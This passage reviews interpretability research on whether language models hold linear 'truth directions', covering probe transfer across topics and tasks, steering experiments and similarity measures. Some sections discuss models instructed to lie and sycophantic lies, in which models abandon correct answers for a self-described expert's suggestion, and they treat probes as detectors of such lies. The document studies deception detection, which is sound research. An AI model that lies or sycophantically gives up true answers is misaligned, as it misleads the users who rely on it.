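| Relevant premise | Llama-2-7b | No layer gave an accurate verdict unaffected by premises | Every layer where probes beat chance, though here the verdict should change |
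| Irrelevant or scrambled premise | Llama-2-7b | None of the layers reported | Layers 14 to 22, for probes on the science questions |
| Role-play conversation, general facts | Gemma 3 27B | From about layers 24 to 26 onwards | Earlier layers gave no reliable reading |
| Role-play conversation, questions on its topic | Gemma 3 27B | None | Inverted from about layers 24 to 26 onwards |
| Science-fiction story | Gemma 3 27B | Mostly held at the layer chosen for the probe | No layer-by-layer comparison |
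| Short conversation ending on the statement | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct | Layers 12 to 20 | No clear failure in those layers |
| Small talk after the statement | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct | None, without an added closing phrase | Layers 12 to 20, when read at the last token |

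## Whether there is one truth direction

A truth direction that survives a change of context may still fail on another topic or task. Researchers disagree about whether language models have "a single truth direction", partly because the phrase can stand for four different claims:

- At a given layer, one direction separates true statements from false ones on every topic.
- At a given layer, one direction does this for every kind of truth and every task, from geography to arithmetic, ethics and checking answers.
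- At a given layer, the honest and lying conditions share a direction.
- The direction stays the same from one layer to the next.

### What the lying experiment can settle

Comparing honest and lying prompts directly tests only whether the two conditions share a direction, but it also gives indirect evidence about whether the direction stays the same across layers. If neither direction changed with depth, the angle between them would stay the same. Yang and colleagues found that in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions start roughly parallel and end about 117° apart on average, so at least one of them must turn by nearly 60° or more. This argument doesn't apply to the attention heads that Campbell and colleagues probed, because each head's output has its own coordinates.

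Finding parallel truth directions in the honest and lying conditions doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction for other topics or tasks. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along one direction and truth about chemical elements along another at right angles to it. If an instruction to lie changes neither, the honest and lying directions will be parallel within each topic, but a probe trained on cities would do no better than chance on elements.

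Mixing both topics in one dataset would not reveal the problem, because the difference of averages would be the same blend of the two directions in both conditions. To find out whether topics share a direction, researchers have to train a probe on one topic and test it on another, which Campbell and colleagues did not do.

### Transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark ran this test on the Llama 2 models, using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the 13B and 70B models, they trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts. With all three probing methods they tried, the probes were over 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish words, which have almost nothing in common with the number comparisons except that they can be true or false.

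Probes transferred less well in the 7B model, where number comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Transfer also improved when the training data included statements with opposite meanings. Marks and Tegmark suggest that training on both kinds of statement cancels out features that correlate with truth in one kind and with falsehood in the other.

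They then tested whether the model uses these directions. Each prompt showed two labelled statements about Spanish words and asked for a verdict on another. At the end of the new statement, they added the probe's direction if it was false and subtracted it if it was true. They measured the effect as

effect = (verdict after the change − original verdict) / (verdict for the opposite class − original verdict)

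where "verdict" is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements just like true ones, or the reverse. The table gives the results for directions computed as differences of averages.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
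|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about numbers can thus reverse the 70B model's verdicts on Spanish words, which is good evidence that the model uses something the two topics share. The last row gives reason to doubt that what they share is truth. Its direction comes from non-factual text that ends in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely one. Probes trained on this text do worse than chance on some of the true-false datasets, yet in the 70B model the direction is better at changing verdicts from false to true than the direction learned from statements about cities.

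Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for these Spanish statements, so part of the effect could come from plausibility. Repeating the experiment on the negated versions, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate the two.

### Less tidy statements

Marks and Tegmark chose clear, simple statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues studied what happens when statements are made less familiar by adding typing errors, rearranging the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured each version's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the text.

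Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. In all four model families, the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. It fell even for questions that the model answered correctly. Larger Llama models were no more robust and may have been less so, whereas Marks and Tegmark found that transfer improved with model size.

However, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of the text, so their results show how well true and false statements remain separated, not whether the direction stays the same. A misspelled name may also prevent the model from recognizing a city, leaving it little to evaluate. The results limit where we can expect to find a truth direction, but they aren't evidence that a model has several.

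Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to dividing statements into only true and false. They add a third label, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim about an invented town. A probe with two classes has to score such a claim anyway, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned that the claim is true.

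A single direction could still describe all three classes if "neither" lay between true and false on the same line. If it lies off that line, the three class averages span a plane, and researchers need a second direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that common linear classifiers do not find reliable directions, and they propose a probe with three classes. Yang and colleagues found that activations for unknown questions formed curves instead of two clusters, which also suggests that one line may be too simple.

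### From statements to answers

The claim that one direction covers every task is much stronger than the claim about topics. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane is the boundary between a linear probe's two classes, at right angles to the probe's direction. The researchers trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested it on eight datasets from three other tasks: answering short questions, summarizing, and completing sentences.

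| Model | Difference-of-averages probe | Best method based on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 77.1% | 64.3% |

The same kind of probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 50.7% on these datasets in Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 50% for chance. Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The variety of the training data therefore seems to matter much more than the amount, as we would expect if each dataset has its own misleading features and only truth is common to all.

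But the probe does not pick up everything that separates right answers from wrong ones in the test datasets. When Liu and colleagues added training data from those datasets, the average accuracy of logistic probes in Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 69.2% to 79.1%, and accuracy on one summarization dataset rose from 64.0% to 90.2%. The extra accuracy may come from truth-related features specific to a task, or only from traces of how the researchers produced the wrong answers, many of which came from other language models.

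Their probe also joins the outputs of attention heads from different layers, so the result is evidence that a linear readout can work across tasks, but weaker evidence that any one layer has a direction that works across them.

Bao and colleagues used a single layer, layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained there on simple statements also separated true from false statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse on several topics with "or". The direction learned from simple statements also transferred to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where these probes outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. It made almost no difference when three of the five worked examples in the prompt were wrong.

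Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Filtering with the direction for simple statements helps somewhat, but most of the model's mistakes get through.

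Weaker models may not have a common direction even for simple statements. In Llama-2-7B, probes had failed on the negated statements of every topic, and Bao and colleagues found a clear peak in the separation of true from false statements for only one topic, Spanish words. To check that the probes were not creating the structure themselves, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. The probes' AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure comes from training.

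A toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that this structure may take time to develop. The network memorized individual facts within a few training steps, but it learned to separate true from false along a line only much later.

### A model's own mistakes

The most direct evidence against a universal direction comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues' *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged whether each answer was right. For each dataset, the researchers trained a probe to predict that judgment from the activations at the end of the answer.

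In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The exceptions were probes for similar tasks. Those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and worked well on each other's data. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and a more complex probe made of 16 small networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

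"Orthogonal" somewhat overstates this, since chance would give cosines much closer to 0. More importantly, these probes detect something different from those of Marks and Tegmark:

| Study | What the labels describe |
|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Whether a statement in the input is true |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether an answer supplied by the researchers is correct |
| Bao and colleagues | Statements in training, then both supplied answers and the model's own answers |
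| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is correct |

If a model learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and may well represent it as true. A probe can detect such a mistake only from indirect signs, such as low confidence or features of difficult questions. Those signs could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia even if the model had one truth direction for both. Azizian and colleagues describe the probes as a way to estimate uncertainty. Their results are good evidence against a universal direction for a model's mistakes, but weaker evidence against one for statements the model can correctly identify as true or false.

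### What a probe for everything proves

Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven datasets together. It did only slightly worse than separate probes for each dataset. This doesn't refute the claim that the geometries are irreconcilable, because a joint probe can work even if the tasks share nothing.

Suppose each of seven tasks has its own truth direction, u₁ to u₇, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. For task i, let the average true activation be at +uᵢ and the average false one at −uᵢ, after subtracting the task's overall average. Then add the directions together:

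w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₇

Since w·uᵢ = 1 for every task, w separates true from false in all seven. Its only disadvantage is that it also picks up noise along the six directions that don't matter for the task. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.2, a separate probe for each task makes almost no mistakes, and w is still 97% accurate. But a sum of only six of the directions is no better than chance on the seventh task.

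In Azizian and colleagues' experiment, adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one jointly, as this example would predict. A probe that succeeds on every task it was trained on shows that a useful direction exists, but not that the model represents truth in the same way for all of them. Held-out tasks are a better test. The 70% that Liu and colleagues achieved on new tasks and the large drops that Azizian and colleagues found both suggest that the representation of truth is partly shared across tasks, but far from entirely.

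### Equally accurate probes with different directions

A low cosine between two probe directions does not prove that the representations are separate, because probes with very different directions can classify equally well. In the simplest case, a model stores the same information twice, in two numbers in the activation that are both high for true statements and low for false ones. A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second will both classify perfectly, even though the cosine between them is 0.

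Another reason is that activations barely vary in most dimensions. For example, an activation might have three numbers, where the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the other two stay within about 0.01 of zero. Probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) would then give nearly identical scores, even though their cosine similarity is 0.1. Real activations have thousands of dimensions like the last two, and a probe's weights on them can be largely arbitrary.

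In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues correct for this with a measure that gives less weight to quiet dimensions:

cos_Σ(A, B) = (A·ΣB) / √((A·ΣA)(B·ΣB))

A and B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. In the example with three numbers, this correlation is above 0.99. Across pairs of real datasets, it accounts for 98% of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

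That success is not very surprising, because probe B was trained on the same kind of data as the test data and is accurate on it, so any probe whose scores closely match B's must be accurate too. The measure shows that two probes can agree even when their ordinary cosine similarity is low, but it doesn't show that the model uses a shared representation.

This is a reason for caution about *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a more recent paper that again finds nearly orthogonal directions. It compares directions for correct answers on school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no ordinary cosine exceeds 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeds 0.10 in absolute value. It would be odd for a model to represent correctness in unrelated ways for school science and for biology, so the cosines may understate the overlap.

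Similarly accurate probes can also affect a model very differently. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that probes from logistic regression and the difference of averages were similarly accurate on the Spanish words. But when both methods used the statements about cities, adding the logistic direction had an effect of 0.13 on false statements, compared with 0.77 for the difference of averages.

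None of this undermines the reversal under instructions to lie. Arbitrary weights in dimensions where activations vary little pull the cosine between two directions towards 0, so they can't easily explain values near 1 in early layers and near −1 in later ones. They could make a complete reversal look partial, though this affects a difference of averages less than a logistic probe.

### General and specific directions

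Ying and colleagues propose that both sides of the debate are partly right. In their view, a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may or may not work on other kinds.

They tested this mainly on layer 33 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five kinds of truth:

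| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| By definition | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Probes trained on one of these kinds of truth sometimes transferred almost perfectly to another. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. This is better evidence for a broad truth direction than a joint probe would be, because each probe was trained on only one kind of truth.

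To find truth directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five general directions, each at right angles to the others. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. The later directions also did well, so there is more than one general truth direction.

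After removing these directions and some that only certain datasets shared, the researchers trained probes on single datasets. The remaining directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others. They may represent separate kinds of truth but could also reflect how the datasets were made. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote most of the statements, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading features.

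They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much steering changed the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with specific directions raised this relative log probability by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%.

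Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the model's answers. This is the case in the example with seven tasks. They also mention a simpler explanation, that their general direction includes features of sycophancy that do not help with factual questions.

Ying and colleagues may have found small effects where Marks and Tegmark found large ones because the tasks differed. Marks and Tegmark changed how the model judged a statement it had already read, while Ying and colleagues tried to change which fact it recalled. A model could use a truth direction to judge statements without using it to recall facts.

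### Sycophantic lies and expected lies

The probes for ordinary truths had AUROCs of only around 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on lies that the user expects. For sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions. They then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in the subject, and proposed an answer. They counted a response as a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the user's, and compared these cases with others in which the user's proposal matched the model's original answer.

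Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave in only 8.5% of the time, and less often when its confidence was high or its original answer was correct. Some of these cases may not be lies, since an unsure model could reasonably defer to an expert. If so, a truth probe should not flag them. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but a model can give a correct answer with low confidence.

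Chat training seems to account for only part of the problem. The AUROC on sycophantic lies was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

The other kind of lie is closer to the experiment by Campbell and colleagues. The user tells the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the reply is a true or false statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. With these reversed labels, a probe would have an AUROC near 0 if it tracked literal truth and near 1 if it tracked the user's expectations, so an AUROC of 0.55 fits neither.

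We would expect such a score if the truth direction under this prompt were roughly at right angles to the ordinary one. Layer 33 is 41% of the way through the model. At the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the honest and lying directions are partway between similar and opposite. The comparison is loose, because Yang and colleagues read activations before the model answers, while Ying and colleagues average them over a finished reply. Probes trained under the dishonest prompt scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, which becomes 0.72 if one reverses the labels, so the two directions seem to have something in common.

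Because the labels are reversed for lies, the joint probe has to rank true statements above false ones in the honest condition and below them in the lying condition. A direction for literal truth can't do both, so the probe must be detecting something closer to whether a statement is what the prompt calls for, much like the intended answer in the two-component model. Its success is therefore not evidence that the two conditions share a truth direction.
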